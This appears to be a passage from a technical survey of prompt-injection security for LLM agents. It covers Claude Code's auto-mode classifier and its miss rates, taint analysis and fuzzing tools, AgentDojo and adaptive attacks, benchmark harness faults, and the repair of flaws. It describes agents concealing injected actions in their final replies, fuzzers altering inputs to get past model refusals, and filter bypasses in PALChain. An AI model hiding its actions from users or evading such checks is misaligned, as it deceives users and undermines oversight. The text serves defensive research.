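In model-based approval, a second model reviews actions instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about the actions it flagged.

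The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, much as Weng's mediator ignores the agent's narration. Anthropic also removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. Without tool results, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. For instance, if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up.

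When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person what to do.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, it's unclear whether the agent may overwrite the work's history. People would also find some of these cases difficult.

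In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having a tired reviewer check the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little protection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Weng notes that auto mode missed a substantial share of risky actions in an independent stress test, especially when the limits of the task were unclear.

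Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

The evidence supports switching to auto mode for people who approve prompts without reading them or have turned them off. Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Those changes are rare enough for a person to give each one some attention.

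### Whether the final reply reveals what happened

When fewer actions need approval, people rely more on what the agent tells them afterwards. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?* that an agent can carry out an injected action and then mention only the user's own task in its final reply.

The agent's reply has the same weakness as an approval dialog that the agent writes. Ordinary code could instead list the completed actions from the tool calls, so that a clerk who asked for a refund would see every payment that went out, whatever the model wrote. Such a list helps most when the user can still reverse the action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. It may be impossible to recover a payment to a stranger's account or take back a leaked address, so those actions have to be checked before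 they run.

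## Finding and measuring the weaknesses

Neither the model nor a reviewer reliably stops an attack, so developers have to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They can search the application's code for paths from untrusted text to a dangerous operation, or attack the running system and count how often it fails. Both methods can mislead, because a code analyser may report a path that no attacker can use, and a test may count an attack that never reached the model.

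### Where taint analysis loses the trail

Taint analysis tests whether untrusted data can reach a sink without an adequate check. The analyser marks data from a source, such as a customer's email, as tainted, then marks every value the program computes from it. A suitable check, such as a parameterised query, removes the mark. If a marked value reaches a sink, the analyser reports a possible flaw.

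To follow data through a function, the analyser usually relies on the function's code or on a written summary of how its inputs affect its output, but an LLM call has neither. In the shop, the analyser can follow the email into the prompt, but no source code describes how the model gets from the prompt to the order number in its tool call. Xu and colleagues report that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established analysers, never mark the model's reply as tainted, so they miss any path that runs through the model.

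The analyser could instead treat every reply as tainted, but this raises too many false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each made up of a value that a program inserts into a prompt and a sink in the same file. Human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could influence the sink in 110 pairs. Tainting every reply flags all 353 pairs, so it finds those 110 but wrongly reports the other 243.

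Their own method, PRISM, supplies the missing summary by observing what happens to each inserted value. Three LLMs compare the value with an example of the model's reply and choose from 25 labels, such as a copied fragment, a translation, a yes-or-no decision or a shell command. Four of the labels mean the value left no trace in the reply, for example because the model ignored it. If a value has only these labels, the analysis stops. Otherwise, another LLM checks whether the program passes the reply to the sink.

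In its best configuration, PRISM found 93.6% of the real flaws (its recall), and 72.5% of its alarms were correct (its precision). LLMs given the code, the prompt and the reply, but not the labels, had recall between 39.1% and 68.2%, with similar or slightly lower precision. PRISM's percentages correspond to about seven missed paths and 39 false alarms, although the paper's error analysis lists 17 of each.

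The labels also help developers decide what to review first. Of the 61 pairs in which the model turned the inserted value into program code, 52 were real paths to a sink, compared with none of the 11 in which it wrote a general summary. But the labels describe the model's reply to an ordinary value, and an attacker would choose an unusual one. Even among the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored", four were real paths.

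Whether an attack works also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection report for OpenClaw on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six attacks still worked, and they attribute the other attacks' failure to the models' safety training. PRISM flagged the vulnerable code in all six cases and none of the repaired versions. A developer who leaves vulnerable code in place because the current model refuses the attack is relying on every later model to refuse it too.

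### Tools that search agent code

LLMSmith, the tool Liu, Deng and colleagues used in their 2024 study of remote code execution, searches an application's code without running it. It looks for chains of function calls that lead from a function users can reach to a sink, and reports each chain as a vulnerability. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues criticise this approach for producing many false alarms and missing many flaws.

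A real agent with three tools illustrates the difficulty. The program read a tool's name from the model's reply, looked it up in a list and called that tool's "run" function. The line of code that makes the call is the same whichever tool the model chooses, so an analyser cannot easily tell which tool's code will run. One of the tools evaluated part of a search request as Python code.

AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers change individual bytes, which is little use when the input must be a sensible request in English. AgentFuzz first extracts the call chains that lead to sinks. An LLM reads the names of the classes and functions in each chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz then runs the agent, scores each request by how close it came to the sink and how well its meaning fits the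 function, and revises the most promising requests. Some revisions change which function the request calls for, and others change the text that becomes the function's argument.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source agents, with no false alarms. Its developers, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, say its precision was 33 times that of LLMSmith, which implies about 3% for the older tool. Perfect precision is less surprising for a fuzzer, because it reports a flaw only after triggering it, and it does not show how many flaws the fuzzer missed. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a later fuzzer that uses a similar approach to find requests that exhaust an agent's resources. It found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

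*TaintP2X* (He, Wang et al., 2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for taint paths. Developers confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five. Seven is few for 75 repositories, but confirmation by a project's developers is stronger evidence than a tool's report.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that examines configuration files as well as Python code. It gives a suspicious path a starting confidence of 0.90 in a function that the model can call as a tool, and 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the scanner detects a safeguard such as a parameterised query, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. A finding in a tool would then fall to 0.18, below the 0.30 needed for the scanner to show it. This rule could hide real flaws, because the recognised safeguards include a simple type check, which confirms that a value is text but not that the text is harmless.

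Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 flaws and raised none. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, and 22 of its flaws concern MCP configuration or exposed passwords and keys, which general-purpose analysers are not designed to cover in the same detail. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so that part of its analysis would miss an email that enters the program in one function and reaches the database in another.

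*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on the same two applications and checked the findings by hand. AgentFuzz found three real flaws, all in Langflow, and Agent Audit found three, all in the coding agent Aider. Dummy keys in test files caused some of Agent Audit's false alarms on Langflow. On Aider, AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains and generated 30 starting requests from the relevant ones, but none of the requests reached a sink.

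The new tool, AgentLens, found 11 flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider. It draws a graph of the agent's components, their suspected weaknesses and the existing safeguards. It then picks paths through the graph and has an LLM write a conversation of up to five turns meant to lead the agent along each path. These results also come from the tool's own developers, but they ran a useful additional test on 20 known OpenClaw flaws. AgentLens found 15 with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two on its own, so the structured search accounts for most of the success.

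| Tool | Input | Method | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Source code | Lists call chains from user-facing functions to sinks | The AgentFuzz comparison | Precision of about 3%, as implied by Liu, Zhang and colleagues |
| AgentFuzz | Source code and running agent | Writes and revises requests aimed at a sink | 20 agents with web services | 34 new flaws in 14 agents, no false alarms |
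| TaintP2X | Source code | Searches for taint paths | 75 repositories | 7 flaws confirmed by developers |
| Agent Audit | Python code and configuration files | Applies 57 rules and traces data within functions | 42 known flaws in 22 samples | 40 found, 6 false alarms |
| PRISM | Code, prompts and example replies | Labels how each value affects the reply, then traces the reply | 353 pairs of values and sinks | About 103 of 110 paths found, 39 false alarms |
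| AgentLens | Code, configuration and running agent | Tests paths through a graph of the agent | 5 coding agents | 44 flaws confirmed on 70 paths |

A flaw in a small code sample is easier to find than one in a large application, so the results can't be used to rank the detection tools. The Langflow and Aider tests suggest that a developer should run both a scanner and a fuzzer. A scanner is fast enough to run after every change. Agent Audit processed 22,009 lines in 0.87 seconds, while AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent.

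### ChainFuzzer and flaws across several tools

Testing tools one at a time can miss harmful combinations of them. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. If the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it, the file's author can run code on the developer's computer. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding such combinations and tests it on 20 open-source agents with 998 tools in total.

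ChainFuzzer first searches each tool's code for dangerous operations, which are functions that run commands or code, send network requests, query databases or render templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence the argument of such a function, which excludes tools that always run the same command. This left 199 tools.

ChainFuzzer then works backwards to find other tools that could supply the dangerous input. Two tools can connect directly, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool accepts one. They can also connect through storage, as when one tool writes a file and another later runs it. These rules produce many senseless combinations, so an LLM discards chains that no realistic task would need. It kept 2,388 chains. The researchers checked a sample of 200 and confirmed every connection in 183 of them. They did not measure how many real chains the method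 missed.

To test whether the agent will follow a chain, ChainFuzzer writes a request that asks for the steps in order, runs the agent and compares its tool calls with the plan. If the agent skips a step or uses the wrong file name, an LLM repairs that part of the request and ChainFuzzer runs the agent again. A request counts as stable once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row. In the sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the whole chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of a request and in 95.45% with the repaired version. ChainFuzzer obtained stable requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

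In the last stage, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful test input, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, it changes the form of the input and leaves the rest of the request alone. On 100 flaws that the full system had already confirmed, the original inputs worked in 91 of 500 trials and the altered ones in 443. The sample favours the altered inputs because it contains only flaws that ChainFuzzer had managed to trigger. Still, the original inputs' low success rate shows that a model's refusals can hide a weakness in the surrounding code from anyone who tests with obvious attacks.

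ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of them (82.7%) needed more than one tool. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours per agent. The count fell to 63 without the search for chains, to 96 without the repair of requests, and to 132 without altered inputs.

In 225 of these flaws, the harmful text came from the user, which matters for a service open to strangers but much less for someone running an agent on their own computer. In the other 140, it came from outside content, which is closer to the hostile email in the shop. Command injection accounts for 121 of the flaws, and Wu and colleagues count one as confirmed when the test input influences a command that the tool runs. Some tools exist to run commands, so maintainers may not accept every such finding as a flaw. The test requests spell out the steps for the agent, so the results show which chains are possible but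 not how often ordinary requests would lead to them.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

Even with a complete list of flaws, the shop would not know how often its assistant obeys a hostile email. Researchers measure this by attacking agents in simulated environments, where no real money moves. Many use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It covers office work, messaging, banking and travel.

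An AgentDojo test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a transaction record that the agent reads contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. The agent works through the whole task, and its tool calls change the simulated accounts, messages or bookings. The benchmark then scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

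Suppose the kitchen shop tests its refund assistant on 50 ordinary messages and 40 hostile ones, first without a defence and then with a strict filter that halts the assistant whenever a message looks suspicious. The results below are invented. The formulas follow the version of AgentDojo's measures in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026).

| Measure | Formula | No defence | Strict filter |
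|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacks that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attacks | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5% |
| Benign utility | Tasks completed without an attack ÷ all tasks without an attack | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Utility under attack | User's tasks completed during an attack ÷ all attacks | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |

The filter keeps the attack success rate very low, but it also stops a third of the ordinary work that the assistant used to complete, and the clerk's task nearly always fails during an attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the shop would still succeed. Attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a defense leaves the assistant useful, since an assistant that was switched off would score 0%.

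Shaw also combines two of the measures into a single score, the average of benign utility and the percentage of attacks that fail. The undefended assistant gets (90 + 85) ÷ 2 = 87.5, the filtered one 78.75, and one that does nothing 50. The score weights attacks and ordinary tasks equally, which is rarely right. A shop would probably accept several delayed replies to prevent one stolen payment, so it should weigh the two measures itself.

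### Fixed attacks overstate defences

AgentDojo comes with attacks that people wrote in advance, so a defence can do well against them just by recognising their typical wording. The same problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers, where many defences that had resisted fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted. In a 2020 study, researchers broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

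*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, into adaptive tests. It starts with a list of existing injections, ranked by how often each succeeds against the defended agent. An LLM reads the list, analyses why some attempts failed and what kind of defence might be present, and writes a new injection. AutoDojo puts the new injection where the existing ones were placed, such as in a hotel review, and runs the agent on several user requests that lead it to read that text. The injection's score is the number of runs that achieve the attacker's goal. After a small, fixed number of rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new injection.

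The simulated attacker sees only which of its attacks succeed. It cannot see the model's internals and does not know which defence is running. Real attackers often have this much information. For example, someone who diverts refunds to an account can count the payments that arrive.

The group tested ten defences with five models. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack when the agent used GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on this model, and AutoDojo raised the rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make.

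GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a newer one might ignore many of the injections that get past the classifier. The 28.0% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a current product, but it does show that the earlier 0% came from the choice of attacks. A low score in AutoDojo would not prove that a defence is safe, because AutoDojo makes only a few attempts. Ma, Li and colleagues cite stronger attackers, with access to the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence, who succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

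They also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let whatever the agent read determine the action than when the user named the action, even if the user left the details open. The clerk who asks the refund assistant to "deal with the new messages" makes the riskier kind of request. A benchmark in which users specify every payment could therefore make the shop's assistant look safer than it is.

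### Faults in the test program

A test can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and its harness, the program that sets up and scores the tests. The paper, which does not name the benchmark, describes four kinds of fault.

First, most attacks never reached the agent. The harness inserted an injection only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise left it out without an error message. It left out 39 of the 43 attacks this way but counted all 43 as attempts.

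Second, the harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. In the shop, if the attacker wanted a refund sent to another account, this rule would count every refund as theft. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs with this rule and with a corrected one that checked the arguments. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the faulty rule and 1.2% under the corrected one. In the 53 misclassified runs, the agent had resisted the attack.

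Third, the harness counted unrelated failures as errors by the defence. If an ordinary task failed because it needed a file missing from the simulated environment, the harness recorded that the defence had wrongly blocked it. It even reported such errors for an agent with no defence. Finally, it saved only overall percentages, so nobody could check individual runs or discover the other faults from the results.

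Shaw built a new harness that won't start if there is nowhere to insert an injection or if an ordinary task can't be completed. The old harness had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the new one, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model opened the source containing the injection in 41 of them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the new harness delivers different attacks. The result also doesn't show that the model is safe, because with only 43 attempts the true rate could still be about 8%, and Shaw did not adapt the attacks to the model.

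Other faults make a system look more secure than it is. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, another small model, failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten simple tasks. Such an agent cannot carry out an attacker's instruction, so its attack success rate would be close to zero even if it had no defences. The rate can also be misleadingly low if an attack never reaches the agent and the harness records the agent's normal behaviour as resistance.

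The audit is one person's study of one benchmark, so it does not show how common these faults are. Nor does it justify dismissing the high rates that Zhu and colleagues found for small open models, since they used AgentDojo and other attacks. But Shaw gives readers of any such study reason to ask whether the attacks reached the agent, whether the scoring checked arguments, and whether the agent could do the task at all.

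Shaw's own harness still has one of these weaknesses. It counts a user's task as complete if the agent used all the required tools, without checking what it did with them, so an agent that refunded the wrong order would count as useful. AgentDojo uses a stricter test that checks what changed in the simulated environment. A shop could do the same by comparing the payments made with those expected.

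### Tracing a harmful call back to its text

After a real incident, the shop knows that £38 went to a stranger's account and needs to find the text that caused the payment. It can find that text only if the application saved what the model read. Shaw's harness records the starting environment, every tool call with its arguments and result, and every decision by a defence. A live system needs a similar record, because a customer may have changed the delivery note by the time anyone investigates.

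The investigator can begin by searching the saved text for the account number. If it appears only in a customer's email, the email is the likely source. This works when the model copies a detail word for word. In a third of the 8,119 cases that Xu and colleagues labelled, the model copied at least a fragment of the inserted value this way. The search fails when the text influenced a decision but none of its recognisable wording was carried over. For example, an email that led the assistant to skip a check may share no phrase with the resulting tool call.

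In that case, the investigator can run the agent again with simulated tools, once with the suspicious email and once without it. A single pair of runs proves little, because the same model can behave differently each time. ChainFuzzer's unrepaired requests, for instance, led to the intended sequence of calls in only about a quarter of runs. If the wrong payment appears in nine of ten runs with the email and in none of ten without it, the email is very probably the cause. If it appears in three of ten runs with the email and one of ten without it, chance could explain the difference.

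Removing one text at a time can also miss a cause. If an attacker put the same instruction in an email and in a delivery note, the payment might still go ahead when the investigator removed either one, so both would look harmless. The investigator would have to remove both at once to see their effect.

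## Repairing the application code

A repair has to stop the attack without blocking the feature's legitimate use. For the shop's order-number bug, a parameterised query does both. Repairs are harder when the application is meant to run what the model writes, and many attempts have left the flaw exploitable.

### What developers do about reported flaws

In the 50 agent applications that Shen and colleagues studied, developers tried to mitigate 159 of the 221 flaws. Mitigation took a median of 11 days and an average of 30, and the slowest took 209. The developers changed nothing for the other 62 flaws. They ignored or disputed 52 of those reports and only responded to the other ten. Most of those ten concerned model output that the application passes to a tool.

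| Strategy | What the developers did | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Added rules that allow or block particular inputs | 93 |
| Secure replacement | Rewrote the feature in a safer way | 34 |
| Security notice | Warned users in the code, the documentation or the running application | 25 |
| Feature removal | Deleted the risky code | 13 |
| Experimental package | Moved the code to a package whose security they take no responsibility for | 12 |
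| Isolation | Ran the risky function in a container or similar environment | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 159 because developers sometimes combined strategies. After the repairs, 104 flaws were no longer exploitable and 12 were exploitable only if a user misconfigured the application. The other 43 (27%) were still exploitable.

In 17 of those 43 failures, the developers had only issued a notice or moved the code to an experimental package, which does not change what the code does. In another 24, they had added sanitisation that an attacker could get around. Those 24 are about a quarter of all the flaws they sanitised. Only two failures fall outside these groups, although developers replaced, removed or isolated code 49 times. Shen and colleagues do not give a success rate for each strategy, but replacing, removing or isolating code probably works better than sanitisation. Developers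 may also have chosen these strategies for flaws that were easier to fix.

Repairs failed more often on flaws where the application passes the model's output to a tool as arguments. Of these 52 flaws, 24 (46%) remained exploitable after an attempted repair, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%).

Such a repair failed repeatedly in PALChain, a LangChain component that answers arithmetic and logic questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. Originally, PALChain ran whatever the model wrote. After researchers reported this as CVE-2023-36258, the developers added a filter that parsed the code and rejected certain imports and functions. Researchers got past it with a built-in function that the filter didn't reject. After the developers blocked that function, researchers used Python's introspection features, which let a program inspect its own objects and reach forbidden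 functions indirectly. The developers blocked the names of those features too, but many other ways around the filter remained.

A LangChain developer eventually conceded that a filter listing forbidden code can never guarantee safety. A list of permitted code would be safer but would limit the questions PALChain could answer. LangChain instead moved PALChain to its experimental package. Langroid chose a list of permitted operations for its table calculations, but gaps in its checking code still allowed the February 2026 bypass.

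Many agent projects can now run in a container, an isolated environment that limits the damage from code that a filter misses. Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't start a container for every session. A container also doesn't help when the tool is meant to change something outside it, such as the shop's order database. Someone must still decide how much access the container gets, for example whether it can connect to the internet.

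Developers of MCP servers had more success. Shi and colleagues sorted the repairs of 41 server flaws into the same categories and found that four of the flaws (10%) were still exploitable. Nineteen of the repairs were secure replacements and 17 were sanitisation. None consisted only of a notice or a move to an experimental package, whereas 17 flaws in the agent applications received nothing more. Excluding those 17 would lower the agent applications' failure rate from 27% to 18%, so the difference in strategy explains part of the gap.

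These server repairs were large, changing an average of 204 lines across three files, and took an average of 37 days. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when Shi and colleagues finished collecting their data.

### Automated repair of the LiLCVE flaws

Coding agents can write patches, so they might speed up this work. Ma and colleagues tested five repair tools on the 116 flaws in LiLCVE, pairing each with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5) for 20 configurations. SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless specialise in fixing reported software problems, while OpenHands and Aider are general programming agents.

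Each flaw had security tests and functionality tests. The security tests ran several variants of the attack, so that a patch couldn't pass just by recognising one malicious string. The functionality tests checked that the feature still worked, and the team kept only those that both the vulnerable version and the developers' repaired version passed. For the shop's order-number bug, the security tests would send several malicious values to the lookup code, and the functionality tests would check that ordinary order numbers still returned the right orders.

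A patch counted as successful if it built and passed every test of both kinds. Pass@1 is the share of flaws for which a tool's single submitted patch succeeded. Across the 20 configurations, Pass@1 averaged 25.8% for the flaws that depend on the model and 36.6% for the ecosystem flaws, which an attacker can exploit without the model. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex did best on the model-dependent flaws, successfully patching 22 of 41 (53.7%).

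The averages include GPT-4o, a 2024 model that repaired only about 10% of the model-dependent flaws. Without it, the averages rise to 31.0% and 42.2%, so including the older model doesn't explain the gap between them.

Success also varied with where the application used the model's output. The table pools attempts from all 20 configurations. Some categories have fewer than 20 attempts per flaw because Agentless and AutoCodeRover work only on Python projects.

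| Use of the model's output | Flaws | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as code (C1) | 20 | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| Run as a database query (C2) | 7 | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| Privileged action through a tool (C3) | 7 | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Displayed on a screen (C4) | 4 | 5 of 64 | 8% |
| Processed by a parser (C5) | 3 | 33 of 60 | 55% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the higher rate for code execution flaws to their explicit calls to functions such as eval. Parsers have a defined format, so it is easier to work out what they should accept. For a query or a refund, the repair tool has to decide which of many well-formed requests are legitimate. This explanation is plausible, but the smaller categories are weak evidence for it because repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent tests. For example, a single flaw in a Python project accounts for 20 of the 64 attempts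 at display flaws.

The published overall totals for Aider were probably swapped. They are four repairs with DeepSeek and 11 with MiniMax, but the category counts add up to 11 with DeepSeek and four with MiniMax. A swap wouldn't affect the averages above.

A successful repair of a model-dependent flaw cost between $0.07 and $10.11 on average, and the highest costs were for GPT-4o, which rarely succeeded. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex cost $0.51 per successful repair of these flaws and $0.83 per successful repair of ecosystem flaws. A developer who has to check every patch will probably spend far more on checking the patches than on generating them.

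### Whether the model makes a flaw harder to repair

LiLCVE concludes that flaws are harder to repair when exploiting them depends on the model. All 20 configurations did worse on those flaws, but the gap varied greatly. It was 18.5 percentage points for OpenHands with DeepSeek, 2.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, and 3.0 for SWE-agent with GPT-5.2-Codex.

The two groups of flaws also differ in ways that could affect how hard they are to repair, such as programming language and severity. The team therefore used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds of a repair are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and an odds ratio below 1 means that model-dependent flaws have lower odds of repair.

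Before controlling for these other factors, the team found an odds ratio of 0.578, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.350 to 0.957. The ratio stayed between 0.557 and 0.595 when they controlled for one factor at a time, but rose to 0.776 when they controlled for all of them at once. If tools repair 36.6% of ecosystem flaws, a ratio of 0.578 means they repair about 25% of model-dependent flaws, and 0.776 means about 31%, so the controls remove roughly half of the difference in repair rates.

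The team takes the 0.776 as further confirmation because it is still below 1, but gives no confidence interval for it. If the interval were proportionally as wide as the first one, it would run from about 0.47 to 1.28, which is compatible with no difference. The study provides some evidence that model-dependent flaws are harder to repair, but doesn't establish that the model is the reason.

Longer patches could be part of the explanation. The developers' own repairs changed a median of 43 lines for model-dependent flaws and 14 for ecosystem flaws, and the regression did not include patch length. The team examined every changed passage in the longer patches and judged that all of them concerned how the code handles the model's input or output. This suggests that the model's role makes the repairs longer, although this finding relies on the reviewers' own labels.

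The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points between model-dependent flaws and conventional software flaws, but this comparison is much weaker. The conventional figure matches the average of seven scores from other benchmarks, while the figure for model-dependent flaws averages all 20 configurations. Six of the seven scores come from versions of SWE-bench, which consists of ordinary software problems rather than security flaws specifically.

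### A keyword filter in LlamaIndex

Two of the failed patches show what the repair tools got wrong. In CVE-2024-12911, LlamaIndex let the model write SQL and ran it on SQLite, a database program that stores each database in a file. SQLite's ATTACH DATABASE command opens a second database file and can create one that doesn't exist. An attacker who got the model to write this command could create files on the computer running the application.

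The repair tool added a filter that searched the SQL for dangerous words before running it. This stopped the attack but also blocked harmless queries that used a name such as "attach".

The LlamaIndex developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, which lets an application supply a function that SQLite calls to check each action a query would perform. Their function blocks attaching a database but allows ordinary reads. A query can still read a column called "attach" because SQLite treats reading a column and attaching a database as different actions. SQLite identifies these actions itself, so the application no longer has to infer them from the query's text.

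### Escaping one message path in ChuanhuChatGPT

CVE-2024-3402 is a cross-site scripting flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT. The application displays chat messages with Gradio, a library for building web interfaces, and the application's developers had switched off Gradio's setting that removes active content.

The repair tool found the code that prepares messages for display and made it escape HTML. Escaping replaces characters that have special meaning in HTML, so the browser shows a script as text instead of running it. The patch blocked three variants of the attack. However, the same code had a shortcut that returned messages with existing display formatting without escaping them. An attack written in that form still worked, so one security test failed.

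The developers turned sanitisation back on at the point where Gradio displays the message. Every message passes through that point, including those that take the shortcut. The repair tool could have added its escaping to the shortcut too, but it would then have had to find every other route to the screen, and developers would have had to remember to add the check to any new route.

In both cases, the repair tools' fixes were flawed because they checked the text on its way to the sink. In LlamaIndex, the check was wrong about what the text would do, and in ChuanhuChatGPT, some of the text never reached the check. The developers' repairs both control what happens at the sink instead.

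### Blocking the attack without breaking the feature

The 20 configurations failed in 571 attempts to repair model-dependent flaws. In 102 of these attempts, the tool produced no usable patch. The other 469 produced patches that failed: 219 failed only the security tests, 120 failed only the functionality tests, and the rest didn't build or failed both kinds of test. Some patches also changed the wrong part of the code, and the paper's failure categories overlap.

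The patches in the first group kept the feature working but left at least one attack open, so the paper's label for them, "Security Only", is misleading. Among failed patches, 72.3% pass only one kind of test. The paper presents this figure as the share of all generated patches, but that share is about 51% when the 201 successful patches are included.

Blocking these attacks often seems to damage the feature. Of the 321 patches that passed the security tests, 120 (37%) failed the functionality tests. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pair of tests on 100 conventional vulnerabilities in Python projects, and only 15 of the 119 patches that stopped the exploit (13%) failed the functionality tests. Differences between the models and tests may account for some of this gap, but the gap is consistent with the LlamaIndex case, where the dangerous and legitimate queries use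 the same feature.

*Vul4Py* also shows that conventional flaws are hard to repair. OpenHands repaired 41 of the 100 flaws with Claude Sonnet 4. The same model repaired four when it had to write a patch from a prompt without running code, even though the prompt identified the lines the developers had changed. Bui and colleagues conclude that running the program, seeing tests fail and revising the patch matter more than a specialised prompt.

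Functionality tests alone can't show that a patch is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent frameworks using GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. It found 170 patches that passed syntax and functionality checks but kept a vulnerability or introduced a new one. Some left out a necessary security control, and others applied one incompletely.

The LiLCVE tests never run a live model. Instead, they feed prepared malicious outputs to the application's code and check what happens. This makes the tests repeatable and means that a patch can't pass just because a particular model refused the attack. But the prepared outputs can't cover everything a model might write, so a patch that passes could still have a gap. The tests also don't show how easily an attacker could get a model to produce those outputs.

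Application developers can test their own code in the same way. The shop could send its payment code a refund request with an unfamiliar account number and check that the code rejects it, then send a legitimate request and check that the refund goes through. These tests don't call a model, so the shop can run them after every change without paying for model use or worrying that the model's output will vary.

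### Newer models and stricter tests

GPT-5.2-Codex, the most successful model in the LiLCVE experiment, is no longer among the newest. Studies of newer models have used conventional vulnerabilities, so they show how repair ability is changing but not whether the gap for model-dependent flaws has narrowed.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested agents on SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. The LiLCVE paper lists a score of 26.2% for SWE-agent with GPT-4o, so the improvement appears very large.

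But SEC-bench accepts a patch if one known malicious input no longer crashes the program. When a fault in one part of a program caused the reported crash in another, 64% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed the code involved in the crash. In one case, Ruby's compiler had arranged some data wrongly, and the part of Ruby that runs compiled programs crashed when it read that data. The agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines still read wrongly arranged data, so the patch, like the one in ChuanhuChatGPT, covered only one of the routes by which bad data could arrive.

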